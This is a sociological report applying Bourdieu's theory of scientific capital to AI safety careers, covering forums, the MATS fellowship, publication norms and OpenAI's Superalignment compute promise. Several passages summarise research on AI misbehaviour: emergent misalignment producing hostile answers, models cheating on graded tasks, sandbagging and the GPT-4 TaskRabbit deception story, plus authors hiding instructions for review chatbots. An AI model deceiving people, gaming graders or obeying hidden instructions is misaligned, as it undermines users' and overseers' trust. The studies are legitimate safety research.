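# Peer recognition and institutional power in AI safety careers

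## Bourdieu's two kinds of scientific capital

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Its researchers, like those in other fields, compete for standing, which they can gain through colleagues' admiration for their findings or through running a team, holding a budget or deciding who may use a company's computers. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002), who wrote about competition among scientists from the mid-1970s until shortly before his death, drew this distinction between two kinds of standing. He had mostly universities in mind, and AI safety differs from them in at least one important way, because private companies own the most capable models, which are the subject of much of the research.

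An ordinary chemistry department might include a crystallographer who developed a method fifteen years ago that laboratories all over the world now use. She chairs nothing, sits on no appointments committee and has trouble getting the department to pay for her travel. The dean of her faculty isn't known for any discovery, but he decides which vacancies the faculty fills, who moves into the new building and which grant applications the university signs. Doctoral students would ask the crystallographer whether a result is right, but if they wanted a job, it would help them more to be on good terms with the dean.

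Bourdieu (1991), in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, describes science as a field, meaning a social arena with its own stakes and rules, in which people and institutions compete for position. They compete with and for scientific capital, the accumulated resources that give a person or an institution weight in the field. In his last lecture course at the Collège de France, published in English as *Science of Science and Reflexivity* (2004) and in Spanish as *El oficio de científico* (2003), Bourdieu compares capital to piles of chips of different colours. The chips are a player's winnings from earlier rounds and also what the player can bet in the next one, so anyone who knows how they are distributed now can make a decent guess at who will win later. To play at all, one has to care about the stakes. A crystallographer's neighbour in the law faculty may have no idea why it matters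 that a bond angle is off by two degrees.

Fields differ in autonomy, the degree to which they judge work by their own standards rather than those of business, the state or other outside powers. Outsiders make demands on an autonomous field too, but its members turn those demands into problems of their own. Bourdieu gives the example of probability theory, where questions from law and economic life were turned into mathematics. The sociologist Patrick Champagne describes the extreme case in his preface to Bourdieu's *Les usages sociaux de la science* (1997), the text of a lecture to researchers at INRA, the French national institute for agricultural research. In advanced mathematics, Champagne writes, a producer may have no customers except his worst competitors. Outsiders have no say in judging his work because they can't tell whether a proof is any good.

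At the other end are subjects where results make money. In the preface to the lecture course, Bourdieu lists medicine, biotechnology, genetics and military research. He worries about scientists in these subjects who follow the logic of the research and have their colleagues' respect, but end up on the margins because large, almost industrial teams have taken over and public funds are scarce. He mentions an American company that tried, at the end of 2000, to stop a journal article showing that its vaccine against the AIDS virus did not work. Their colleagues' respect did not protect the researchers from that sort of pressure.

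### Recognition from competitors, authority from an institution

In Bourdieu's 1991 definition, the "capital of strictly scientific authority" rests on recognition that peer competitors grant for a competence shown in specific successes, above all in solving problems. A plainer name for it is peer recognition. The field, in its present state, has to accept both the problem and the solution as real. Chemists could give the crystallographer credit because they already agreed that molecular structure was worth knowing and on what counts as determining one. Where researchers have not settled such questions, they will have more trouble awarding credit and be more likely to quarrel over it.

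Peer recognition is also informative because the peers are competitors. The people best able to judge the crystallographer's method were working on rival methods and would rather have been right themselves. When they adopt hers anyway, that is better evidence of its quality than a compliment from the university's press office.

Bourdieu calls the other component social authority in matters of science. It rests on "delegation from an institution, most often the educational system", and it is partly independent of scientific authority, more so where the field has less autonomy. Elsewhere he calls it temporal capital, in the sense of temporal as opposed to spiritual power. In this report it is called institutional power, meaning power over research that comes with a post, a budget, a right of access or an allocation of compute (the processing capacity researchers use to train, run and study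 AI models). In the lecture course, Bourdieu is referring to ministers, deans, rectors and scientific administrators, whose authority extends as far as their institution does.

Institutional power matters in science largely because research costs money. Bourdieu points out that the sciences depend on two kinds of resources. One is knowledge and skill, which scientists mostly carry in their heads, and the other is money for salaries and for instruments such as the cyclotron at Berkeley. The mix varies considerably by discipline. By his account, mathematicians and historians spend little or no time seeking funds, while physicists and sociologists spend a lot. The more a discipline depends on such funds, the more its scientific disputes go to administrators, who are not necessarily the people best placed to settle them. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A researcher can write a conceptual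 argument about machine goals with little funding, but needs institutional resources to study the internal workings of an unreleased model.

### How the two contaminate each other

Bourdieu does not believe that people divide into types as cleanly as the examples of the crystallographer and the dean suggest. He says that one can separate the two kinds of capital only by a "distinction of reason", a scholastic term for a distinction that the mind can draw within something that cannot actually be divided. He gives several arguments for this.

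Over time, scientific authority tends to turn into social authority, which can then hold off new scientific authority. In another twenty years, the crystallographer's method is the standard one, her former students hold the chairs, and she referees for the big funders. A young chemist with a better method has to get past all of them. This can happen without bad faith, since she may sincerely think the new method is sloppy.

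In Bourdieu's account, social authority gains legitimacy by presenting itself as pure technical reason. A dean who closes the electrochemistry group because he dislikes its head announces that the faculty is concentrating on areas of proven excellence. After a few years of such decisions, the areas he funded do have the better publication record.

Readers who know a scientist's rank cannot easily ignore it when they read that scientist's work. Bourdieu writes that judgements of scientific success are always contaminated by knowledge of the author's place in the social hierarchy. In France that hierarchy runs through the grandes écoles, the country's elite colleges, and in the United States through the ranking of universities. In the lecture course he cites a finding by Cole that how often physicists are cited by other physicists depends on the university they come from. This is suggestive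 but not decisive, because strong universities try to hire strong physicists. If they succeed even moderately well, the same pattern would appear even if readers paid no attention to affiliation.

The part of Bourdieu's argument most relevant to AI safety concerns what happens when a field's autonomy falls. This contamination gets stronger, and people with purely temporal power over institutions become better able to exercise what he calls "a nominally scientific authority (at least in its effects)". The parenthesis matters because the effects can be the same whether or not scientists respect the person's judgment. Suppose the dean remarks that a certain line of research is finished. His chemists might come to believe it, or they might think he is talking nonsense and drop the line anyway because he signs the grant applications. Nobody does the research in either case, but the dean has gained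 real scientific prestige only if the chemists believe him.

Bourdieu also argues that the more autonomous a field is, the more its ranking by scientific capital differs from its ranking by temporal capital. In some cases one ranking is roughly the reverse of the other, as he thought he had seen in French faculties of arts and human sciences. In a field that depends heavily on outside powers, then, one would expect the same names near the top of both rankings. But matching rankings alone are poor evidence that a field has lost its autonomy, because they also occur when an institution promotes its best scientists.

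### Gaining and losing each kind

Scientists earn peer recognition by making a contribution that other scientists acknowledge in public, for example by citing it. In the lecture course, Bourdieu holds that recognition brings more capital when it comes from a more recognised scientist. The definition is therefore circular, though not viciously so. It works like a method of ranking web pages that counts a link for more when it comes from a page that many others link to.

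Scientists who have credit get more of it. When several authors sign a paper, or several people make the same discovery, the best known of them gets most of the credit. Bourdieu illustrates this with Harriet Zuckerman's research on the order of names on scientific papers. Nobel laureates can let a junior colleague go first because readers will notice the laureate regardless, and the laureate also gains a reputation for generosity.

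Peer recognition is also fragile. Bourdieu describes researchers who lose the benefit of a lifetime's work because a rival reaches a result a few days, sometimes a few hours, before them. Such defeats are rare, but any researcher can lose recognition more slowly. According to the publisher's summary of *Les usages sociaux de la science*, capital based on peer recognition is more open to challenge than institutional capital, because scientific novelty always breaks with current assumptions. The most innovative researchers sometimes meet violent opposition from their own institution, according to the same summary.

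People gain institutional power by other means. The fullest list is second-hand, from *A distribuição dos capitais científicos entre os docentes do programa de pós-graduação*, in which Chiarello, Marassi and Fasolin apply Bourdieu's scheme to the accounting faculty of a Brazilian university. On their reading of Bourdieu, people acquire this power through political strategies, which consist of sitting on examining boards and commissions and attending meetings and ceremonies. These activities take time, which may explain another point they attribute to him, that it is extremely difficult in practice for one person to accumulate both kinds of capital.

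A little evidence supports Bourdieu on this point. *The rise of professors of economics and business studies in Switzerland* (2017) traces a group that as a whole gained scientific reputation while its members moved into more powerful positions outside the university, but individual professors rarely held much of both kinds of capital. A profession can therefore seem to have combined the two when different people hold them, and only counting person by person can show whether it has. The Brazilian evidence is weaker. Chiarello and colleagues found a good deal of scientific capital and little institutional capital among the accountants they studied, but their data came from a national assessment that, by their own account, favours research and teaching, so one would expect roughly that imbalance.

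The two kinds of capital differ in whether they can be passed on. Institutional power belongs to a post, so when a dean retires, his successor gets all his powers and he keeps none. Peer recognition, as Bourdieu describes it, attaches to a person's name. A crystallographer cannot pass hers on to anyone, and her employer cannot take it from her when she leaves. But Bourdieu notes that how colleagues receive a researcher's work depends in good part on the standing of the laboratory it comes from, so her students start out with some credit they have not yet earned.

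### Which conversion is easier

Conversion is the use of one kind of capital to get the other, as when a much-cited paper leads to a professorship or a directorship leads to a place on the author list. According to Chiarello and colleagues, Bourdieu held that political capital turns into scientific capital fairly quickly, because people in institutional positions control the production of research and the training of future researchers. He thought scientific capital turns into political capital more slowly, since a strong scientific reputation helps a person gain power continuously but only a little at a time.

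Bourdieu's own 1991 article agrees that scientific authority converts slowly into social authority, a change he says happens "over time". He makes the quicker conversion, from temporal power to scientific authority, depend on the field's autonomy. As autonomy lessens, the holders of temporal power become more able to exercise a nominally scientific authority. The ease of conversion therefore depends on the field. A dean in a pure mathematics department who makes claims about number theory will mostly embarrass himself, whereas researchers may well defer to an administrator's scientific views if he controls their field's only cyclotron.

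Weak scientists have a reason to want the field's autonomy to fall. In the lecture course, Bourdieu says that those with the least strictly scientific capital tend to call on outside powers to help them win their scientific fights. He calls this the law of Zhdanovism, after Stalin's cultural enforcer Andrei Zhdanov.

Bourdieu's own career shows how slowly scientific recognition can turn into institutional power. In 1993 he received France's highest science prize, the Gold Medal of the CNRS, the national research centre. *Bourdieu 1993* (Wacquant, 2013) reconstructs the ceremony from archives and personal testimony; Wacquant was Bourdieu's co-author and writes as an admirer. Bourdieu stunned the dignitaries in the front row by using his speech to demand a fair share of posts for his students and collaborators, whom gatekeepers had long kept out of the CNRS and another leading Paris institution.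 He had about as much recognition as French science could give, and he was still asking in public for jobs for them. However, he also held a chair at the Collège de France and had run his own journal since 1975, so he was not a pure example of the crystallographer's type. The medal is mixed too. Wacquant notes that Bourdieu had classed it as a mark of intellectual, not bureaucratic, capital, but a state body awards it and a minister presents it.

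### Where AI safety researchers work

Employers in AI safety are more varied than the ones Bourdieu wrote about. Frontier laboratories, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have their own safety teams. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers there can study models before their public release, and they report to managers whose firm sells those models. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research evaluate models or develop methods for keeping them under control. They rely largely on donations and grants, and some of their work requires model access, which is permission to study a model beyond ordinary public use, for instance its weights (the numbers that training produces), its training records or an unreleased version.

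Some governments run institutes that test advanced models, such as the British AI Security Institute. Research groups like the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley belong to universities, which have deans. Independent researchers live on small grants or savings and publish on internet forums as often as in journals. They hold no post, so any standing they have must come from another source.

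Bourdieu's account of social authority fits AI safety awkwardly. He described this authority as delegated by an institution, usually an educational one, and in France ultimately by the state. In AI safety, a company often delegates it. His worries about profitable research suggest that he would have seen this as a plain case of weak autonomy, but he did not analyze the case himself, and treating a laboratory's head of safety as a kind of dean extends his theory.

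Bourdieu also observes that temporal power tends to be national while scientific capital tends to be international. A chemist in Osaka does not depend on a dean in Lyon, so she can say what she likes about his faculty's results. But a frontier laboratory's power crosses borders. Researchers in London and California may both need the same company's permission to do their work, which makes it harder to find a foreign colleague who can criticize the company without risk.

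### Prestige and what it rests on

Prestige, finally, is the overall esteem a person enjoys in the field, whatever it rests on. This definition leaves open what peers are responding to when they esteem someone. It might be the person's work, their post, or things that tend to come with a post, such as a large audience and an early look at new models. Many people talk as if prestige were simply whatever peers grant. Under that definition, prestige in AI safety would always come from peers rather than from power, even if every one of those peers looked only at job titles.

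Bourdieu's theory offers a way to tell the two kinds of capital apart because it makes a testable prediction. In a field with little autonomy, a change of post should change how colleagues receive a person's scientific judgement, even when the work is unchanged. Suppose an independent researcher writes a paper arguing that a popular test for deceptive behaviour in AI models does not measure what it is meant to measure, and a few people read it. Six months later she is leading a safety team at a frontier laboratory. If colleagues now cite the same paper, teach it and redesign their tests around it, her new post is part of the reason. The effect should reverse when she leaves, and it should be much smaller in a more autonomous field such as pure mathematics.

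A proper test would have to compare her with similar researchers who did not get a laboratory job, because laboratories hire people whose reputations are already rising, and her paper might have found its readers anyway. It would also have to consider what she is judging. If she has spent months working with an unreleased model, her colleagues are right to give her opinion of that model more weight, because she has evidence they lack. That deference is not a sign of weak autonomy in Bourdieu's sense, although it does mean that a company has decided who gets the evidence. The best test cases are those where her job gives her no extra evidence, such as when she criticises a published proof. Even then, one would have to check whether colleagues agree with her because her argument convinced them or because she can offer them jobs.

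## How AI safety researchers earn recognition from peers

In early 2025, a group led by Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, reported that teaching a language model to write insecure code can make its answers malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it a little further on 6,000 artificial programming tasks with security holes in the answers. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the retrained model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of cases, as intended. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It suggested a contract killer to a user who was fed up with her husband. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment.

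The group needed no special help from a frontier laboratory to run the experiment. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to ordinary customers, and the group found the same effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights Alibaba lets anyone download. Truthful AI had no frontier model and few jobs to offer, so other researchers had little to gain from flattering it. Reputation is harder to rule out as a reason for the paper's recognition, because the group included a well-known researcher, Owain Evans. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* credits the paper to "Owain Evans et al", although Betley led it.

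### From preprint to replication

AI safety results usually appear first as preprints, papers that researchers put online before peer review if their employer allows it. Other machine-learning researchers do this too, partly because the date on a preprint shows who had a result first. Anyone can judge a preprint, but most people decide whether to read it from its title, a chart and the names on it. The reward at this stage is attention. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, Adam Gleave of the safety non-profit FAR.AI says that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. Researchers have less reason to submit to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, if their clout mostly depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

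Some authors also post on a forum, or post only there. Readers can read the whole argument and reply in public straight away. The author gets objections while there is still time to act on them, and others can see how well the author responds.

If the authors submit the paper to a conference, its reviewers judge it next. They get the full paper, usually without the authors' names, although a reviewer who saw the preprint will know who wrote it. Acceptance gives the authors a credential that a university hiring committee understands. But Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML condemned the practice on its ethics page. ICML also forbade authors to respond by hiding instructions to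 the chatbot in their papers.

Later authors may then cite the paper. Citing it takes little effort, and a citation from someone who skimmed the abstract adds as much to the total as one from someone who reran the experiment.

Reruns and extensions take time and money, so they are better evidence of respect. Other researchers reran and extended the work on emergent misalignment within months. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credited Betley's group with the discovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper from that June. They produced the effect with other training data, with reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training. To look for a cause, they used a tool that picks out recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. Several patterns corresponded to "misaligned personas", and the pattern for a toxic persona controlled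 the effect most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

Betley's group found the effect with a customer's access to GPT-4o, which did not let them inspect the model's internals. OpenAI's staff could inspect their own models, and used that access to offer an explanation. University researchers have since pursued the explanation without privileged access. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked in Bonn with four models whose weights are public. By turning up individual internal patterns, they got misaligned answers from previously well-behaved models up to 62 per cent of the time. They could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains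 and domination.

Other teams have complicated the finding. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is uneven across test questions. They could partly predict the scores from a model's internal activity before the harmful training. At Anthropic, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated freely on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said the task would be graded. This suggests that the effects of bad training don't always spread as far as they did in GPT-4o, though it doesn't refute Betley's finding because the experiment was different.

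*Nature* published Betley's study in January 2026, about seven months after OpenAI's paper. By then the people best placed to judge the work had already built on it. Publication in the journal brought the study to a much wider public, including readers of Pulzo's Colombian news story *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, which also reported that the rate of harmful answers rose to 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1.

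### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The two forums that matter most for peer recognition are LessWrong, a general discussion site of the rationalist community, and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that LessWrong's team opened in 2018. They share a database, and every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

| | Conference | LessWrong | Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
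| Who judges | A few reviewers | Any registered reader | Members and moderators |
| What they see | The paper, usually without names | The post, the username and other people's comments | The same, plus how members reacted on LessWrong |
| Time to a decision | About three months at best | None; posts appear at once | Up to three days for non-members |
| Reward | A publication that outsiders recognise | Readers, comments and karma | Promotion to the Forum, a separate karma score, sometimes membership |

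According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the AI Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. The best way to join was to write a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong and take part in the discussions. The Forum was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about someone's work. According to the FAQ, the bar for membership was "higher than working on AI Alignment professionally", partly because letting members promote posts takes a good deal of trust.

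In principle, Alignment Forum membership is close to peer recognition in Bourdieu's sense, and an employer can't grant it. In practice, the moderators had to know that a person existed. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a moderator describes three routes: writing comments that members promoted, attending an event whose participants the moderators thought should get in, or being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, describes applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing until a co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator he knew. The 2021 rules improved on this by letting non-members submit directly and promising at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. Even so, the FAQ described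 the members as researchers at a handful of organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and their collaborators. Those organisations may simply have hired the best people, but applicants whom no member knew still had more to prove than members' colleagues did.

Karma is the running total of votes that readers give an author's posts and comments. The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma score, which comes from members' votes. A researcher therefore gains standing there from people who already have it, as with Bourdieu's scientific credit.

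LessWrong's team built a voting system for comments in which readers say separately whether they appreciate a comment and whether they agree with it. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, later adopted it. Only the appreciation vote changes the author's karma, so a well-argued comment that most readers think is wrong can still earn a lot of karma. Karma also accumulates with volume. Someone who writes three sensible comments a week for five years will have a lot of it, while a difficult proof that only six people can follow may earn its author almost none. A high score does show that regular readers have appreciated someone's writing for some time. That is useful to know before a first conversation, but an employer can learn little from it about whether the person's experiments hold up.

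### Selection by mentors

Newcomers have no papers for peers to judge, so their first recognition often comes from an established researcher who agrees to supervise them. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, organises such supervision on a large scale. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a non-profit.

MATS also selects its mentors. It describes a "chain of trust" in which its staff choose advisers, the advisers choose mentors and the mentors choose fellows. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors. Twelve advisers from non-profits, safety teams at AI labs, policy groups and grant-makers scored them out of ten, with a median of four advisers per applicant. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged seven or more, and it accepted some who averaged between five and seven to keep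 a variety of research areas. It also accepted one late applicant because that person was "very prominent in the field".

The evidence is mixed on whether the panel favoured its own specialities. Half the advisers worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and MATS took 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control. But half the advisers also worked on interpretability, and MATS took only 7 of the 24 applicants in that field.

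MATS at first kept the advisers' names private, as in anonymous peer review, so they could be frank. Critics replied that statistics about unnamed advisers gave outsiders no way to check the chain. One added that anonymous review is a recent invention in science without a great track record. MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Hobbhahn, Gleave and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, so readers could judge those advisers' standing.

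MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the latest admission figures, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors in that summer's cohort, the program's largest so far. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned web analysis whose provenance is unconfirmed, gives a more detailed count of 2,203 applications and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7 per cent. Language models did the early screening and scoring, so the process ended for nearly two thirds of applicants before mentors reviewed them. The remaining 804 chose mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked 189 of them.

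Mentors' choices are a rough guide to how fellows will do. In a companion analysis, also unsigned, MATS (2026) compares application data from earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave. The application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted who got in but were unrelated to later ratings, perhaps partly because those admitted had all scored well. References from AI safety organisations counted for more in selection than other references, but other facts about the applicant mostly accounted for their modest link with later ratings. The ratings are also a little suspect. Mentors scored fellows on four separate qualities, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that each mentor may have been recording a single overall impression.

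Fellows who do well earn a good reference, and some also publish. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, those who work with Anthropic's mentors often get funding to finish their project, which usually results in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A few years later, the same people may be judging each other's work.

### Why some safety researchers skip conferences

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor now at the University of Montreal, had been urging safety researchers outside universities to publish in the usual venues. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) retells their answers as a single conversation. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger calls this a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so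 it describes some people's reasons but doesn't show how common they are.

Krueger concluded that funders should insist on work that outsiders can read. He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition. People who want to enter the area have to talk to them, and nobody more skilled shows that their work is wrong. Krueger said he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. If he is right, these researchers are avoiding the competitors whose approval Bourdieu thought worth having.

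Several readers rejected the idea of a moat. One pointed out that forum posts are free, so rivals can easily read them. Another believed the researchers' stated reason, that publication requirements took more time than they were worth. A third estimated that getting results into a conference would cut the amount of real research on some projects by half or more. This reader wrote mostly about neuroscience and had no peer-reviewed papers on his alignment work, yet he thought far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than was usual for someone two years into the field. He sometimes read a published paper closely and wrote to its author, who would reply that he might be the first person to read it that closely, apart from the referees and close collaborators.

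In another reply to *Publish or perish*, a researcher who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought the forum far superior. He argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in the comments, where everyone can learn from the objections. Krueger's main supporter wrote for both forums and peer-reviewed venues. He found that his thinking had to be clearer for reviewed work, and he thought referees would quickly dismiss much of what forum users call progress as half-finished or a duplicate of work its authors hadn't heard of.

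Both sides have a point, because the two systems catch different mistakes. A forum reader who has thought about alignment for ten years will spot a hole in an argument about machine goals faster than a tired conference reviewer. But a team that has reinvented a method from 2016 needs a reader who was working on it then, and that person probably isn't on the forum. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of language by computer, told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computations, "don't meaningfully engage" with the established venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods. A Transformer reader replied, without giving a source, that most MATS fellows do publish at a main conference and that those who don't are doing work academics find uninteresting. If he is right, the complaint is partly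 out of date, though a paper can pass review and still overlook earlier work.

Standing on the forums also carries over poorly to academia, where a researcher who is famous among a few hundred forum users can be seen as a crank. Krueger reports that some established academics have seen unsupported claims on LessWrong and decided that its users are too ignorant to recognize their own ignorance.

### Apes, scheming and groupthink

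The most detailed criticism of peer judgement in AI safety comes from within the field, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the British AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded feats like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace at first believed that apes could learn language, but when he reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee's sessions, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding for ape language research disappeared after he published his findings.

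Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming. One of their examples, among the most cited pieces of evidence for scheming, is the story that GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, by claiming to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and the full transcript isn't public. In a well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers, and the models did so. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models that merely follow instructions would do the same. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had been through formal peer review. One note from Apollo Research was widely cited even though Apollo had labelled it less rigorous than its standard for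 a published paper.

This work won plenty of recognition from colleagues, through citations and discussion, before anyone had done much to check it. Summerfield and colleagues, whose own article was also a preprint, think the social setting is partly to blame. They write that most of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects human-level AI soon, which creates a constant risk of groupthink. They don't give a count of the overlap. They also say that their criticisms don't apply to every paper, that the field is good at sharing data and code, and that more studies now use proper control conditions.

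Transformer reports that much of the field lives in London or around San Francisco, and that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier laboratory. Many of the non-profits depend on the same few funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was more practical to hire people he already knew because a stranger has to be vetted, while with someone familiar "it's just so much easier".

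Friends and close colleagues can be competent reviewers of an AI safety researcher's work, and they often criticise a draft more harshly than a stranger would, but they are not fully independent. Small academic specialities are similar, since their members also marry each other and review each other's papers. Reviewers who share assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. If ten friends all expect AI systems to start deceiving people soon, and all ten like a paper that seems to show it happening, their approval is stronger evidence of its quality than one person's would be, but much weaker than that of ten strangers. Reviewers who will soon need the author's help also have a reason to be gentle.

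Formal review does not automatically fix this. When *Nature* published the study of emergent misalignment, it ran a commentary by Richard Ngo, who compared current AI research with the early study of animal behaviour. Ngo is a sensible choice, but he also wrote one of the four introductions to the field that the Alignment Forum's FAQ recommended to beginners.

The recognition for emergent misalignment is more convincing because people outside the circle could try the experiment themselves, and some did. OpenAI was selling the model in question and so had a commercial reason to hope the effect wasn't real, but its researchers confirmed it. The group in Bonn worked with public models, so it needed nobody's permission. Readers of the TaskRabbit story couldn't test it and could only decide whether to trust the people who told it.

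### Work that impresses peers

Others worry that researchers care too much about recognition. The anonymous post *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* argues that people choose research that looks good to colleagues over work that would do more to reduce risk. Its author complains of ever more elaborate research on the details of existential risk when somebody should be doing the dull work of lobbying in Washington. The post is only a couple of sentences long and offers no evidence, but one of Krueger's critics made a similar argument against him. The critic wrote that grants, jobs and status go to visible output, so researchers already have an incentive to put it ahead of real progress. Academics have seen colleagues respond to this incentive by splitting one finding into several papers and overselling each of them.

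The worry is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of how much risk a piece of research removes. Citations, karma and mentors' ratings all reflect what other researchers think of the work. MATS advertises that its participants have more than 150 papers and 7,800 citations, which shows that other people use their research. A lobbyist with no citations might have done more for safety than any of them by persuading one senator to change a bill.

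## What laboratory posts and budgets control

Managers in a frontier laboratory decide who gets processors, who may study an unreleased model, whom to hire, which papers can be published and when a model goes on sale. Each of these decisions is a form of institutional power, and one person rarely makes them all. Researchers can admire a colleague's proposal without being able to give her the processors she needs to carry it out. Even a scientist who leads a team the company has publicized can still have to ask someone else every quarter for the resources it needs.

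### Using compute and deciding who gets it

Suppose a safety researcher trains a model on a thousand processors for a week. Her name will go on the paper, but the manager who approved the run controls the compute, because he could have given it to the chatbot team instead. Outsiders easily confuse using compute with controlling it, since anyone who runs very large experiments looks powerful, even though she may have no say in whether she gets to run another one.

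In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between reviews. Kahn (2024) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on refusals of these requests, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation ranked above them. A team leader could argue for more compute but couldn't overrule any of these people.

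### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had run its alignment team. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

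The promise was less definite than it sounded. The 20 per cent applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If capacity had doubled every year, that amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total after three years. OpenAI also called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem and expected many other teams to contribute, which left it unclear how much of the compute was for the team. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody explained how to spread the amount over the four years. It could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

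Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all said it never got close to 20 per cent. It received far less through the regular budget, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. An exact figure is available only second-hand, from an online summary of the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). The summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the team's share at between 1 and 2 per cent, often on the company's oldest hardware.

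Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike supported their account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. The team finished some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, though it could have pointed out that the promise still had three years to run.

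Kahn's sources also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital inside the company to win arguments about compute. In November 2023 he voted, as a board member, to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever didn't formally leave OpenAI until May 2024, but he never returned to work, so for about six months one of the team's two leaders had no access to its work. Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the failed dismissal, and another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, even a co-founder in good standing couldn't get his team the compute OpenAI had publicly promised it.

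The board's formal power was also limited. The board was entitled to dismiss the chief executive and did, but it had to take him back because the employees wouldn't accept the decision.

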